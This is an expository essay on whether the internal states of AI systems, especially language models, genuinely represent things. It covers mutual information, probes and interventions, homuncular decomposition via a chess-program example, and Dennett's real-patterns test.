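# Whether the internal states of AI systems are genuine representations

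## What it means for an internal state to represent something

A representation is an internal state of a system that stands for something and can do so correctly or incorrectly. Researchers attribute such states to brains, robots and computer programs. For example, they write that a pattern of numbers inside a language model represents a city, the position on a game board or the falsehood of a sentence. Philosophers disagree about whether such claims state a fact about the model or are only a convenient way to describe it.

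A tree usually adds one ring a year, so the rings in its trunk carry information about its age. A forester can use the rings to tell the tree's age, but no process in the tree does. A robot with a stored map, by contrast, can use the map to choose its route. The research institute SRI worked on a mobile robot called Shakey from 1966 to 1972. It had a limited ability to model its surroundings and could carry out tasks that required planning and route-finding (Nilsson, *Shakey The Robot*, 1984). If someone changes the entry for a doorway in a robot's map, the robot takes another route. If the entry is wrong, the robot may drive at a wall, and the error explains why.

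The question about AI systems is whether they use the information in their internal states, as a traveler uses a map, or whether it is only there for others to read, as a tree's rings show a forester its age. A researcher who reads a city's location off a language model's internal numbers has so far shown only that the information is available to an outsider. The model may or may not use it.

### Vehicle and content

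Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as ink on paper, a stored symbol or a pattern of numbers. The content is what the vehicle stands for, such as a street layout. Egan (2018), in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, notes that a representation has causes and effects only through its vehicle. Content adds a "satisfaction condition", the condition under which the representation is accurate.

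Egan's example is an adding machine. One mapping sorts the machine's physical states into numerals, which identifies the vehicles. A second mapping assigns numbers to the numerals, which gives their contents. The machine adds if, under these mappings, the states for *n* and *m* together cause the state for *n + m*. The first mapping depends on how the machine's parts cause one another to change. Numbers cause nothing, so the second mapping needs some other justification. Much of the dispute about AI systems is over what could justify the mapping from vehicles to contents in those systems. Something about the system may fix the contents, or whoever describes the system may pick them.

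A representation is correct when its satisfaction condition holds and misrepresents when that condition fails. A map that shows a bridge where the river has none misrepresents the crossing, but it is still a map of that river. Tree rings cannot misrepresent. Egan, in *How to think about mental content*, classes tree rings and smoke as cases of what philosophers, after Paul Grice, call natural meaning, and contrasts them with states that can misrepresent. If a severe drought leaves a tree with fewer rings than years, a forester who counts the rings to find the tree's age will make a mistake, but the rings themselves do not misrepresent the age.

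### Information, use and content

Three claims about a state R and a property z are easy to confuse: that R carries information about z, that the system uses this information, and that R has z as its content.

"Information" has a technical meaning here. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes the relevant quantity to be mutual information, which rests on entropy, the average surprise in learning the value of a variable. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit; a foregone conclusion has none. If H(z) is the entropy of z, and H(z|R) is the entropy that remains for someone who knows R, then the mutual information is

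I(R;z) = H(z) − H(z|R).

Suppose z is a yes-or-no property that holds of half of all inputs, for example that the subject of a sentence is plural. Suppose R is an internal state with two values that matches z 90% of the time, with errors equally common in both directions. Without R, the uncertainty about z is 1 bit. With R, one answer has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, so

H(z|R) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits,

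and R carries about 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits about z. That may look low for a 90% match, but a coin toss would match z half of the time and carry nothing.

The calculation gives the same result in the other direction. R also takes each of its values half of the time, so H(R) is 1 bit, and someone who knows z still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty about R, which again gives 0.53 bits of mutual information. The results match because H(z) − H(z|R) equals H(R) − H(R|z) for any two variables. Mutual information therefore cannot be used to determine which of the two represents the other. If carrying information were enough for representation, the plural subject would represent the model's internal state just as much as the state represents the subject. In *Use and usability*, a review of how several sciences use the word "representation", Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that, on a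 pure information view, causes and effects represent each other.

Mutual information also doesn't measure accuracy. If R *mis*matched z 90% of the time, it would carry the same 0.53 bits, because anyone who knew this could reverse the reading. Baker and colleagues give the example of prism glasses that flip the image entering the eyes. A person who has just put them on reaches left for an object on the right. The natural explanation is that their visual system misrepresents where things are, even though its states carry as much information about the scene as they would without the glasses. Information doesn't determine a single content either. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one, and their activity correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with an element of texture. If correlation were enough for representation,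 the cells would represent all three at once.

A system can contain information without using it. The information may be in a form that the rest of the system cannot readily use. Baker and colleagues point out, for example, that the signals leaving the retina contain what is needed to identify an object, but that a simple decoder could read it only after further processing. Information can also be relevant and easy to read and still have no effect on what the system does.

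Using a state is also different from using the information it carries. In Yetman's example, a map of Toronto could soak up spilled milk or guide a walk, but only the walk depends on what the map shows about the streets. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, which nobody uses to choose a route through the city.

A state with content can be correct or incorrect. Even if a system relies on the information R carries about z, R might be about something that usually accompanies z. Or there might be no standard that makes R incorrect when z is absent, in which case R is only a cause of the system's behaviour. Whether learning or design can supply such a standard is a question for theories of error.

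### Symbolic programs

The vehicles are easy to find in a symbolic program. *Rethinking the Physical Symbol Systems Hypothesis* (2023) gives the classical picture, in which symbols are distinct physical patterns that combine into expressions, and processes create, modify, reproduce and destroy those expressions. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) presents a planning program of this type. The program's model of a situation contains expressions such as At(Box1, B), for "Box 1 is at place B", and its operators turn one model into another. The operator for going from m to n applies only if the model contains At(Robot, m), which it replaces with At(Robot, n). A plan is a sequence of operators that turns the present model into one in which the goal holds.

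A programmer can point to the place in memory that holds At(Box1, B). What the expression stands for seems just as obvious, partly because the English label helps the reader. If "G47" replaced "Box1" throughout, the program would produce the same plans with a different name in them. If the symbol stands for a particular box, it must be because of how the program operates on the symbol and how cameras and motors connect it to the box, or because somebody has decided to read it that way.

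### Language models

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes a language model as a network of simple units, or neurons, arranged in layers, with a numerical weight on each connection. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a function to it and passes on the result. Programmers don't set the weights by hand; training adjusts them over a vast number of examples until the network is good at predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The weights then stay fixed while the model processes a text, but the activations, which are the neurons' values, change with every input.

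Most language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer then adds something to it. With h for the vectors that enter a layer, and without a rescaling step, the computation that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* is

h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention moves information between positions in the text. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention lets the vector for "it" take in information from "class". The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. The result, h″, goes to the next layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

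The simplest candidate for a vehicle is a single neuron. But individual neurons often respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated things, according to Barez and colleagues, so many researchers look at directions instead. A direction is a combination of neurons, each with a fixed weight. To find how far a set of activations points along it, one multiplies each activation by its neuron's weight and adds the products. For two neurons and the direction (0.6, 0.8), activations of (3, 4) give 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, while activations of (4, −3) give 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, although both neurons are active.

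The score is called a projection. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge, where a large projection means that the model represents the input as strongly involving the bridge. The projection need not measure an amount of anything in the input, since being the Golden Gate Bridge does not come in degrees.

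A feature is a unit or direction that researchers interpret in this way, and a property is what they say it stands for. They test such interpretations with two basic tools. A probe is a small model trained to predict a property of the input from the network's activations. An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see how the output changes.

Millière and Buckner use grammatical number to show how the tools work together. After "The keys to the cabinet", the verb should be "are", to agree with "keys" and not with the nearer noun. Researchers train a probe on sentences whose subjects are labeled singular or plural, then test it on new sentences. If it does well, the activations carry information about number. To test whether the model uses this information, the researchers erase it from the activations while trying to leave everything else intact. If the model then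 makes agreement errors it did not make before, it was using the information. Millière and Buckner report that erasing number does impair agreement. But they do not think passing both tests is enough for a state to have content, because a mere link in a causal chain could pass them too.

### Two ambiguous words

Machine learning researchers call almost any intermediate vector a "representation". Landau and Keren (2026) quote a canonical 2015 paper in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that defines deep learning as representation learning, in which each module turns the representation at one level into a slightly more abstract one. In this sense, every layer of every network, including a language model, contains representations by definition. Yetman, following the philosopher William Ramsey, objects that if the word applies to every causal step between input and output, it no longer identifies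 anything useful to theory.

Landau and Keren object less to the engineering sense, which they consider productive for engineers. They worry about results that start out in that sense and end up as claims about what models represent. They discuss the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 to explain evidence that models' activations become more alike as the models grow, so that inputs that lie close together in one model tend to lie close together in another. According to the hypothesis, this happens because all the models come to approximate a single underlying reality. But comparing distances between activations compares vehicles, and does not settle what any of them stands for. The similarity may also be weaker than it looked. Larger models offer more opportunities for chance correlations, and when Gröger and colleagues (2026) controlled for this,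 many of the reported similarities disappeared.

"Feature" has a different defect, which is that people use it for both vehicle and content. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that it sometimes means a component of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. So "which features does the model have?" can be a question about how the network stores things or about which things it keeps track of, and answering one doesn't answer the other.

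Even those who use "feature" for the vehicle apply it to different things. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists neurons, directions, components of circuits (subnetworks that produce a particular behaviour) and the elements that a sparse autoencoder learns. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few elements from a large learned list. Using "feature" only for the vehicle and "property" for what it is said to stand for at least removes the larger ambiguity between the two.

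### Four positions

Deciding whether an internal state represents something doesn't require a view on consciousness. The question is about states of a system's parts, such as an expression in a planner's memory or a direction in one layer of a network. Yetman takes cognitive maps and parse trees as the model for such states, and people use both without being aware of them. Someone can hold that a direction in a network represents plural subjects and also that the network experiences nothing.

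There are four main positions on whether such states really represent. Realists hold that whether a state represents, and what it represents, are facts about the system that do not depend on any interpreter. Interpretivists hold that to have content is to be predictable and explainable under a certain kind of description. Deflationists such as Egan hold that the inner computational structure is real, but that its content is an explanatory gloss that theorists choose for a purpose. Eliminativists hold that many or all of the states researchers call representations are only causal steps and have no content.

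## Explaining a mind by breaking it into simpler subsystems

Anyone who explains a mind by its internal representations faces an old objection. Suppose people see a tree because their eyes and brain produce an inner picture of it. The picture does nothing unless something looks at it. An inner viewer's seeing would need an explanation too, and a second picture inside that viewer would need a second viewer. Each step assumes the ability to see, which the inner picture was supposed to explain. Lancaster University's *Homunculus problem* compares this regress to a set of Russian dolls.

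Philosophers call such an inner agent a homunculus, Latin for "little man". Balderas Rosas (2014), in *Homunculi, the mereological fallacy and crypto-dualism*, notes that Descartes warned readers against imagining a pair of eyes in the brain that look at the images from the retina. But Descartes also suggested that the soul could look at these images.

*Brainstorms* (Dennett, 1978) states the argument in a form that applies to any kind of representation. A thing is a representation only for someone who uses it, and that user must understand it and have beliefs and goals to do anything with it. So a psychology that includes representations needs a homunculus, an inner user, which makes it circular or endless. Dennett calls this Hume's Problem because David Hume did without an inner self and had each idea call up the next by association, which Dennett thinks could not have worked. The same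 objection applies to saying that an AI system uses its internal states "as a traveler uses a map", because a traveler already knows how to read a map.

### Dividing the homunculus

In 1961, the psychologist Fred Attneave argued that a regress follows "only if we try to make the homunculus do everything" (quoted in Nizami 2017, *Reductionism ad absurdum*). If processes outside the homunculus perform some of the functions involved in seeing, the homunculus has fewer left to perform. A theorist may even put a smaller homunculus inside it, as long as the outer one performs some function that the inner one does not. If seeing involves ten functions and each layer performs at least one of them, there can be at most ten layers.

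Fodor (1968), in *The Appeal to Tacit Knowledge in Psychological Explanation*, tells a deliberately silly story about how people tie their shoes. A little man in the head takes the volume *Tying One's Shoes* from his library, reads the first instruction and presses a button labelled with the same words, which makes wheels and levers move the left hand. The obvious objection is that this doesn't explain how the little man reads. Fodor replies that the explanation lies in the instructions, and that the little man is only a "representative pro tem", a stand-in for mental faculties that no psychologist can yet describe. What he stands in for can also be reduced by dividing his work among simpler parts. When he reads "take the left free end of the shoelace", he can call a foreman in charge of grasping shoelaces, whose workers have still narrower jobs, such as searching the input for traces of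 shoelace or flexing the fingers of the left hand. Stich and Nichols consider this perhaps the earliest philosophical account of explaining a mind by breaking it into simpler subsystems.

In a 1975 essay reprinted in *Brainstorms*, Dennett argued that AI programmers routinely work this way. A programmer who wants a computer to understand questions in English divides the problem into recognizing questions, telling subjects from predicates and ignoring irrelevant parsings. The first design is a chart of "evaluators, rememberers, discriminators, overseers and the like". The programmer divides each of these homunculi, or little men, into several less clever ones, and continues until those that remain need only enough intelligence to pick the larger of two numbers, which a machine can do. A theorist who uses psychological words assumes intelligence that still has to be explained, and dividing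 the homunculi in this way explains it. Dennett had scorned the idea of replacing the little man with a committee in an earlier book, but he admits in a footnote to the essay that this was "a big mistake".

*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) describes the method for any complex capacity, not only mental ones, and gives the example of an assembly line. The line can build a product because each worker or machine can do one task and the tasks happen in a certain order, so no worker needs to be able to build the whole product.

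### When a decomposition explains something

It is easy to draw boxes and name them. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, finds three conditions in this literature that a decomposition must meet to count as an explanation:

1. The task of each part differs from the capacity of the whole.
2. The task of each part is simpler than the capacity of the whole.
3. The theorist divides the parts again in the same way, until no remaining task requires intelligence.

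Fodor's story about the little man breaks the first condition if it stops with him, because his ability to follow instructions about shoes is what the story was meant to explain. A designer would break the second condition by giving a subsystem a job that requires it to know more than the system it belongs to, and Dennett warns against this.

Dennett argues that the third condition can be met. His argument relies on Church's thesis, the widely accepted claim that a Turing machine (an idealized computer) can carry out any procedure that somebody could follow by rote. A task that requires no intelligence is one that "any fool can do" by rote. So if a theorist breaks intelligence down into tasks that require none, a machine can perform them. Someone who rejects mechanism but still wants to explain intelligence without presupposing it would have to deny Church's thesis.

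According to Cummins, some decompositions explain more than others. A decomposition explains more when the parts are much less sophisticated than the whole and do a different kind of thing, because their organization then has to account for the difference. His example of a poor decomposition treats the noise of the circulatory system as the combined sounds of its parts. This is accurate, but the organization of the parts explains very little. A good decomposition would show how a machine that can only store ones and zeros can solve logic problems.

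### A chess program, level by level

A simple chess program might consider each of its own moves and each possible reply. Someone playing against it would naturally describe the whole program in psychological terms, saying that it *wants* to win, *sees* that its rook is in danger and *decides* to retreat.

One level down are three parts: a generator that lists the legal moves, an evaluator that *judges* how good a position is, and a searcher that *works out* which move to *choose*. The italicized words are still psychological, but we don't need to say that any single part wants to win.

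At the next level, the evaluator adds up the values of the program's pieces (1 for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook, 9 for a queen) and subtracts the values of the opponent's. For each move, the searcher finds the lowest score that any reply could lead to, and it keeps the move for which this lowest score is highest. Suppose the program is 2 points ahead and has two moves. Move A takes a rook, which leads to a score of 7, or 2 if the opponent takes a rook back. Move B takes a pawn, and the opponent can take nothing in return, so the score is 3 after any reply. The searcher keeps move B because its lowest score is 3 and move A's is 2. This description replaces "judges" with adding and subtracting and "works out" with listing and comparing, but it still contains words about chess.

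To find that 3 is larger than 2, the program needs a comparator. In binary, 3 is 11 and 2 is 10. If the digits of the two numbers are a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, the first number is larger exactly when

(a₁ AND NOT b₁) OR (a₁ = b₁ AND a₀ AND NOT b₀).

Here the first digits are equal and the second digits are 1 and 0, so the expression is true and the comparator outputs 1. Nothing about psychology or chess remains in this description, since the same comparator would work for prices.

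Logic gates are at the bottom of this hierarchy of subsystems. A NOT gate outputs a low voltage when its input is high, and a high voltage when its input is low. An AND gate outputs a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. Physics explains this behavior without assuming that the voltages represent numbers. Engineers call a high voltage "1" because they find it useful to read the circuit that way.

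So we stop using psychological words between the searcher and the comparator, which is about where Dennett puts the change. We keep using words for what the states are about further down. We can still say "rook" until the program has turned the board into numbers, and "3" until the numbers become voltages.

Dennett thinks that running a computer program tests a decomposition of the mind into subsystems more strictly than any human critic can. If the program runs, mechanisms have replaced all the homunculi, because a computer cannot execute a box labelled only "choose a good move".

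### What Lycan adds

The philosopher William Lycan developed the approach in 1981 and 1987 under the name "homuncular functionalism". Johnson (2009), in *An Account of the Relationship between Psychological Capacities and Neurobiological Activities*, describes Lycan's hypothetical device for recognizing faces. A viewpoint locator determines whether the face is in profile or straight on. An analyzer encodes the face, a librarian looks for a match in memory, and a public relations officer has the name spoken aloud. The analyzer consists of a projector, which lays a grid over the face, and a scanner, which gives each square a 0 or a 1. The scanner contains a light meter, which contains photosensitive chemicals.

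Lycan uses the example to argue that "function" and "structure" are relative to a level. The scanner is part of the structure when we explain how the analyzer works. When we explain how the scanner itself works, scanning is the function and the light meter is part of the structure. On this view, no single line divides the mind's software from the brain's hardware.

He also holds that a part's function is what natural selection favored it for, and that describing parts by their purposes becomes gradually less apt from the face recognizer down to the chemicals. Cummins does not require a history of selection. For him, a part's function is whatever ability of the part someone uses to help explain a capacity of the whole system, so it can differ between explanations. The heart functions as a pump in an account of how blood carries oxygen, but as a noise-maker in an account of a psychological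 disposition that depends on hearing one's own heartbeat.

This difference matters for content because, on Lycan's view, an internal state's job is a fact about its history, and that fact might help settle what the state represents. Cummins holds that the job depends partly on which capacity somebody set out to explain, which a deflationist about content can easily accept.

Johnson objects that Lycan conflates dividing a task into subtasks with dividing a physical system into parts. To get from the subtasks to the parts, one has to find out which parts carry out which subtasks. A segment of DNA, for example, is the "carrier of hereditary information" under another description, not a component of it. Matching parts to subtasks is easy to overlook in the chess program, because its programmer wrote a separate routine for each box in the chart, but it is most of the work in explaining a brain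 or a trained network.

### Do psychological words apply to parts?

The neuroscientist Maxwell Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker argued in 2003 that the whole approach rests on a misuse of psychological words, which apply to whole living creatures and not to their parts. They cite Wittgenstein's remark that only a human being, or something that behaves like one, can be said to see or be blind, or to be conscious or unconscious. A person needs a working brain to decide, they argue, but the brain itself does not decide. They call the mistake of saying that it does the mereological fallacy, after mereology, the study of parts and wholes.

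Balderas Rosas explains that they regard the misuse as a fallacy only when people draw conclusions from it. Scientists can also avoid the charge by using a word in a derivative sense, extending it by analogy, giving it an unrelated technical meaning or using it as a metaphor.

Dennett's reply, which Figdor quotes, is that the parts have only "hemi-demi-semi-proto-quasi-pseudo" versions of the capacities. The chess program shows how this could be a serious answer. Its evaluator "judges" positions in a very thin sense, which we can specify exactly by describing the level below, where it adds and subtracts piece values. The reply works much less well when nobody can describe the level below. If a researcher writes that one layer of a network "decides" whether a sentence is true and can say nothing more about how, readers can't tell how far this is from real deciding. They may then draw the conclusions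 that follow from real deciding, and Bennett and Hacker's warning applies.

Balderas Rosas raises a dilemma about the step from psychological words to mechanical ones. If the step takes us from one kind of thing to another, the theory looks like dualism. If the theorist never takes the step, the decomposition only redescribes what it was supposed to explain. The theorist can avoid the dilemma by denying that the two vocabularies divide the world into mental and physical things. Switching vocabularies then doesn't change what is being described, just as the chess program is the same program whether we describe it as choosing or as comparing.

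### Can a part do what the whole does?

Figdor argues instead that nothing is wrong with giving a part the same capacity as the whole, which scientists do constantly. A piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and a machine lifts boxes with the help of a camshaft that lifts valve covers. Nobody calls these explanations circular. Psychologists also explain wholes this way. In 1981, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a model of learning in which adaptive systems anticipate and predict, and they suggested that it might hold for groups of neurons as well as for whole animals.

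Figdor also thinks Dennett's talk of diluted capacities makes the theory impossible to test. If defenders answer every report of memory in a part of the brain by saying that it isn't *real* memory, no finding could count against the theory. Figdor would instead use mathematical models to settle whether a part of the brain really has a capacity. In the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff proposed in 1978, a person judging whether a blurry image shows a house or a face accumulates evidence until it reaches a threshold, and then answers. The model captures the trade-off between speed and accuracy. Researchers have since applied it to fruit flies, without knowing beforehand whether it would fit. If it also fits a part of a brain, Figdor sees no reason to deny that the part decides, and psychology then has no need to posit homunculi.

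Chess programs support part of this. Many of them look several moves ahead with a procedure that contains itself. Write V(p, d) for the value of position p to the player whose turn it is, looking d moves ahead. Then

V(p, 0) = the material score of p, and

V(p, d) = the highest value of −V(p′, d − 1) over all positions p′ that one move can produce.

The minus sign is there because what is good for one player is bad for the other. To evaluate a position five moves deep, the program evaluates other positions four moves deep, so each part does the same kind of task as the whole. The explanation isn't circular, because d falls by one each time and the procedure stops when d reaches zero. So the first condition, that the parts' tasks must be different, is too strict. But the example depends on the other two conditions. Without the line for V(p, 0), the procedure would never produce a move.

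The drift-diffusion model supports the same conclusion. It describes deciding as adding up evidence and comparing the total with a threshold, and adders and comparators are what Dennett expected to find at the lowest level. Figdor accepts that an explanation is incomplete until someone shows how the parts at each level realize the capacity. Figdor and Dennett therefore disagree less than it first seems. Both think the explanation must eventually reach a level where nothing mysterious remains, and they disagree mainly about whether the word "decide" can still be used at that level.

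Figdor is more cautious about artificial neural networks. People use them widely outside psychology, and Figdor thinks nothing intrinsic to a network determines whether it represents a psychological process.

### Does the regress survive?

Nizami argues that Attneave and Dennett never got rid of the regress. One argument concerns a homunculus that controls two functions. If a smaller homunculus inside it really controls one of them, the larger one controls only the other. The same reasoning at every level leaves each homunculus controlling a single function, so the larger ones were never more capable than the smaller ones. But this describes an ordinary division of labor, in which a manager with nine employees can be responsible for ten jobs while doing only one of them.

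Nizami also holds that a homunculus, by definition, has the same abilities as whatever contains it, and that neurons cannot sit inside other neurons. The definition fits the inner viewer of the original regress, but Attneave and Dennett deny that a theory needs such a viewer. They don't need neurons inside neurons either, just as the comparator does part of the searcher's work wherever it is on the chip.

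A better argument concerns the bottom level, where Dennett describes the simplest homunculi as having only to remember whether to say yes or no. Nizami objects that saying yes or no is making a decision, which is something a whole person does, and cites a 1980 critique of Dennett by Joseph Margolis in support. The objection applies to Dennett's wording but not to a logic gate, because we can describe how its output voltage rises or falls with its inputs without claiming that it says anything.

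Nizami's remaining candidate for the homunculus is the programmer, who designs the program, supplies its input and interprets its output. John Searle similarly objects that a computer is only an electronic circuit without somebody to interpret it. The chess program can select its moves without the programmer present, but somebody decided that a queen is worth 9. Dennett responds in *Brainstorms* by imagining two chess programs that play each other all night and adjust the weights in their evaluation formulas according to the results. By morning both have improved, and nobody knows what the weights are. The programmer no longer chooses the weights, but the example still leaves a role for whoever interprets the output as chess.

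### Dennett's competing neurons

In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still thought the decomposition was basically right but regretted describing it with the words "committee" and "machine". A committee suggests an orderly bureaucracy, which suits computers because their circuits never risk running out of power and a scheduler allocates processing time by priority. He now thought that neurons have to compete for energy and raw materials, and that the ones that form more effective and influential connections win. He concluded that he had stopped the regress of homunculi "at least one step too early".

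In 2008 Dennett still held that a machine could replace a single neuron. By 2017, in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back*, he located the mindless parts inside the cell, in motor proteins and microtubules, and described neurons as more enterprising than the "obedient clerks" he had once imagined.

Gessell and De Brigard (2018), in *The Discontinuity of Levels in Cognitive Science*, describe a tension between two ways of analyzing the brain. Neuroscientists who study memory usually start at the top, dividing remembering into encoding and retrieval and then looking for the brain mechanisms that carry out each. If neurons have goals of their own, one can also start at the bottom and ask what they are trying to predict. A network might turn out to predict whether some property P is present, even if P appears nowhere in the analysis of remembering. If the two hierarchies don't connect, it is unclear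 which should determine what a measured pattern of brain activity means.

Dennett's revision is about brains, and he explicitly contrasts neurons with computer components. The units of a language model compute weighted sums and do not compete, so his original mechanical bottom level still fits them. But the mismatch could arise without competition, in any system whose lower levels nobody planned, including a trained network. Researchers fully know the bottom level of such a network and can describe the top in ordinary language, but they lack the intermediate descriptions that would explain what the activations stand for.

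### What becomes of content

A complete decomposition does answer Hume's Problem. In the chess program, the searcher uses the evaluator's number to choose the move, and it doesn't have to understand anything to do so. Dennett compares this to a command to dig that goes "straight to the shovel" through a lot of switching, with no one in between to comprehend and obey it. He also notices that the more work has already gone into a representation, the less its user has to be able to do. The searcher only has to compare scores because the evaluator has already judged the positions. If it received only the bare board, it would have to judge the positions well itself.

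Dennett sees two ways to answer whether such states are *really* representations. One can accept data structures as representations that, in a sense, understand themselves, or one can say that they differ too much from maps and sentences to count. If they don't count, he points out, it is no longer obvious that psychology needs representations, since pseudo-representations may do just as well. The program runs the same way on either view, so successfully breaking a mind into subsystems cannot settle whether realists or eliminativists about representation are right.

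Breaking a system into simpler parts doesn't guarantee that the labels are accurate either. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU moved blocks around in a simulated world and answered questions about what it had done. When asked "why" repeatedly, it finally answered "because you asked me to". Dennett explains that Winograd had simply stored that whole sentence in advance. A child who gave this answer would probably also know how a request differs from an order, but SHRDLU did not. Its words suggested an understanding it didn't have, even though no homunculus was left in the program.

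Even when a part does its job, it may be unclear what its states are about. Dennett's example is vision. A signal from a cell in the retina could be read as "red light at location L", but the next stage has no concept of red or of light. At best, it receives a signal that something is "intensely F" at L, where F is a placeholder. Dennett expects any evidence at that level to fit both readings equally well, and he concludes that nobody can assign content to a state before saying who or what has access to it. The chess program's evaluator has access only to the piece's value, 5. The program as a whole also moves that piece in straight lines along ranks and files, which gives it a better claim to represent a rook than any of its parts.

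## The view that observers supply the content

Interpretivists, deflationists and eliminativists all doubt, for different reasons, that a number in a chess program represents the value of a rook whether or not anyone describes it that way.

Researchers have looked for a "truth direction" in language models by training probes on the models' activations to tell true statements, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", from false ones. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) reviews the results. An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell, trained on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Marks and Tegmark later found that large models separate true from false statements along a line, and that changing the activations could switch whether a model treated a statement as true or false. The activations therefore carry information about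 truth and affect what the model does. The three positions differ over what saying that the direction *represents* truth would add.

### Dennett's three stances

Dennett, the best-known interpretivist, distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. From the physical stance, one applies the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, one assumes it will work as designed, as people do when they expect an alarm clock to ring at seven. From the intentional stance, one treats the system as an agent with beliefs and desires and expects it to do what is rational given those beliefs and desires.

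In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) applies all three stances to the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. A cell is on at the next step if exactly three of its eight neighbors are on, stays as it is if exactly two are on, and is off otherwise. Someone taking the physical stance uses this rule to predict every future state of the grid without error.

Some configurations of cells behave like objects. A five-cell "glider" moves diagonally across the grid, and an "eater" can destroy a glider in four ticks. Someone who knows this can predict a good deal from the design stance without calculating the state of any cell, although stray debris may break the eater and make the prediction wrong.

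One could even build a universal Turing machine out of such parts, and it could play chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing version would take about 10 trillion cells. On a screen with cells a millimeter wide, it would be three kilometers across. An observer who knows which groups of cells stand for which moves can predict the machine's next move by adopting the intentional stance and asking what a good player would do. The prediction fails if the program plays badly, but the alternative is to calculate trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

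According to Dennett, talk of beliefs is accurate to the extent that it predicts behavior in this way. He compares beliefs to centers of gravity, which help describe the forces on a thing even though they are not objects inside it. One could object that the chess game then exists only for an observer who reads the cells as chess. Dennett replies with a test for whether a pattern is real.

### When a pattern is real

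Dennett uses the name "bar code" for a pattern of five black bars in an image of 900 dots. The image has ten rows of ninety dots, and each row alternates between ten black dots and ten white ones, starting with black. If a printer gets some of the dots wrong at random, one way to send somebody an exact copy of the result is to send 900 bits, one for each dot. Another is to send a description of the bars and a list of the wrong dots. For Dennett, data contain a real pattern if they have an exact description that is shorter than the raw data.

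The length of the list depends on how cleverly one writes it. At 1% noise, about 9 dots are wrong. Ten bits are enough to number any dot, so a plain list takes about 90 bits. At 10% noise, a plain list takes 90 × 10 = 900 bits and saves nothing. But there are better codes. If each dot is wrong with probability *p*, the best code needs an average of about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

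The expression in brackets is the entropy of whether a single dot is right or wrong. At 10% noise it is 0.469, so the list takes 422 bits.

| Noise | Wrong dots, on average | Bits needed to list them | Bits saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

Describing the bars also takes a few bits, so at 50% noise the whole message is slightly longer than the raw data. The pattern is then gone, even though the same program produced the image.

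Someone who knew only the plain list would wrongly conclude that there is no pattern at 10% noise. Dennett therefore counts a pattern as real if a shorter description exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

### Why patterns are not projections

Under Dennett's test, whether a pattern exists does not depend on any particular observer. If somebody rewrote the dots as a string of digits in base 16, people would no longer see any bars, but the data would be just as compressible. Creatures with other senses might notice existing patterns that humans miss.

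A real pattern also lets people win bets. Someone who knows about the bars can bet on the next dot and do better than chance. Dennett uses this against the philosopher Richard Rorty, whom he takes to hold that the patterns we see in each other's behavior exist only in the eyes of the beholders. Astrologers also see an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett points out that people have gotten rich only by "selling the patterns to others", never by betting on them.

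Observers do have a choice, however. Suppose Jones bets on plain bars and accepts many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he makes fewer errors but works much harder for each prediction. Both can get rich, and Dennett says both patterns are real. He thinks the same can happen when people interpret each other. Two friends of a woman named Ella might ascribe somewhat different beliefs to her, and each might predict her behavior well over the years, even if only one of them foresees that she will kill herself. There might be no deeper fact about which friend has described her real beliefs. Dennett's view is much weaker than the claim that any system supports any interpretation, since most interpretations of Ella would yield bad predictions.

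A researcher could apply the test to the truth direction by giving a model 900 statements, half of them true, and writing down a 1 for each statement whose projection is high and a 0 for each whose projection is low. If these digits match the truth 90% of the time, someone who already knows which statements are true can record the digits in 422 bits instead of 900, so there is a real pattern. But the 478 bits saved are just the mutual information between the digits and the truth, at 0.53 bits per statement. The saving therefore shows only that the activations carry information about truth, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age.

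To ascribe beliefs, an interpretivist needs a pattern in what the model does. Saying that the model takes a statement to be true, for example, should help predict how it answers follow-up questions and which conclusions it draws. A rival description might predict these equally well. Friedman and Duede point out that "widely believed by experts" or "common-folk knowledge" would fit most of the statements that a probe learns from. Testing the model on popular misconceptions could distinguish some of these descriptions. If each description predicted some cases better than the other and neither could be improved, Dennett would accept both.

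### Egan's mathematical function and its gloss

Deflationists look for the objective facts in the computation inside the system, while Dennett looks for patterns in what the whole system does. In her Brains Blog precis of her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan claims that no special relation connects a mental state to what it is about, that a state of the same kind could have had a different content or none, and that people always attribute content for some practical purpose.

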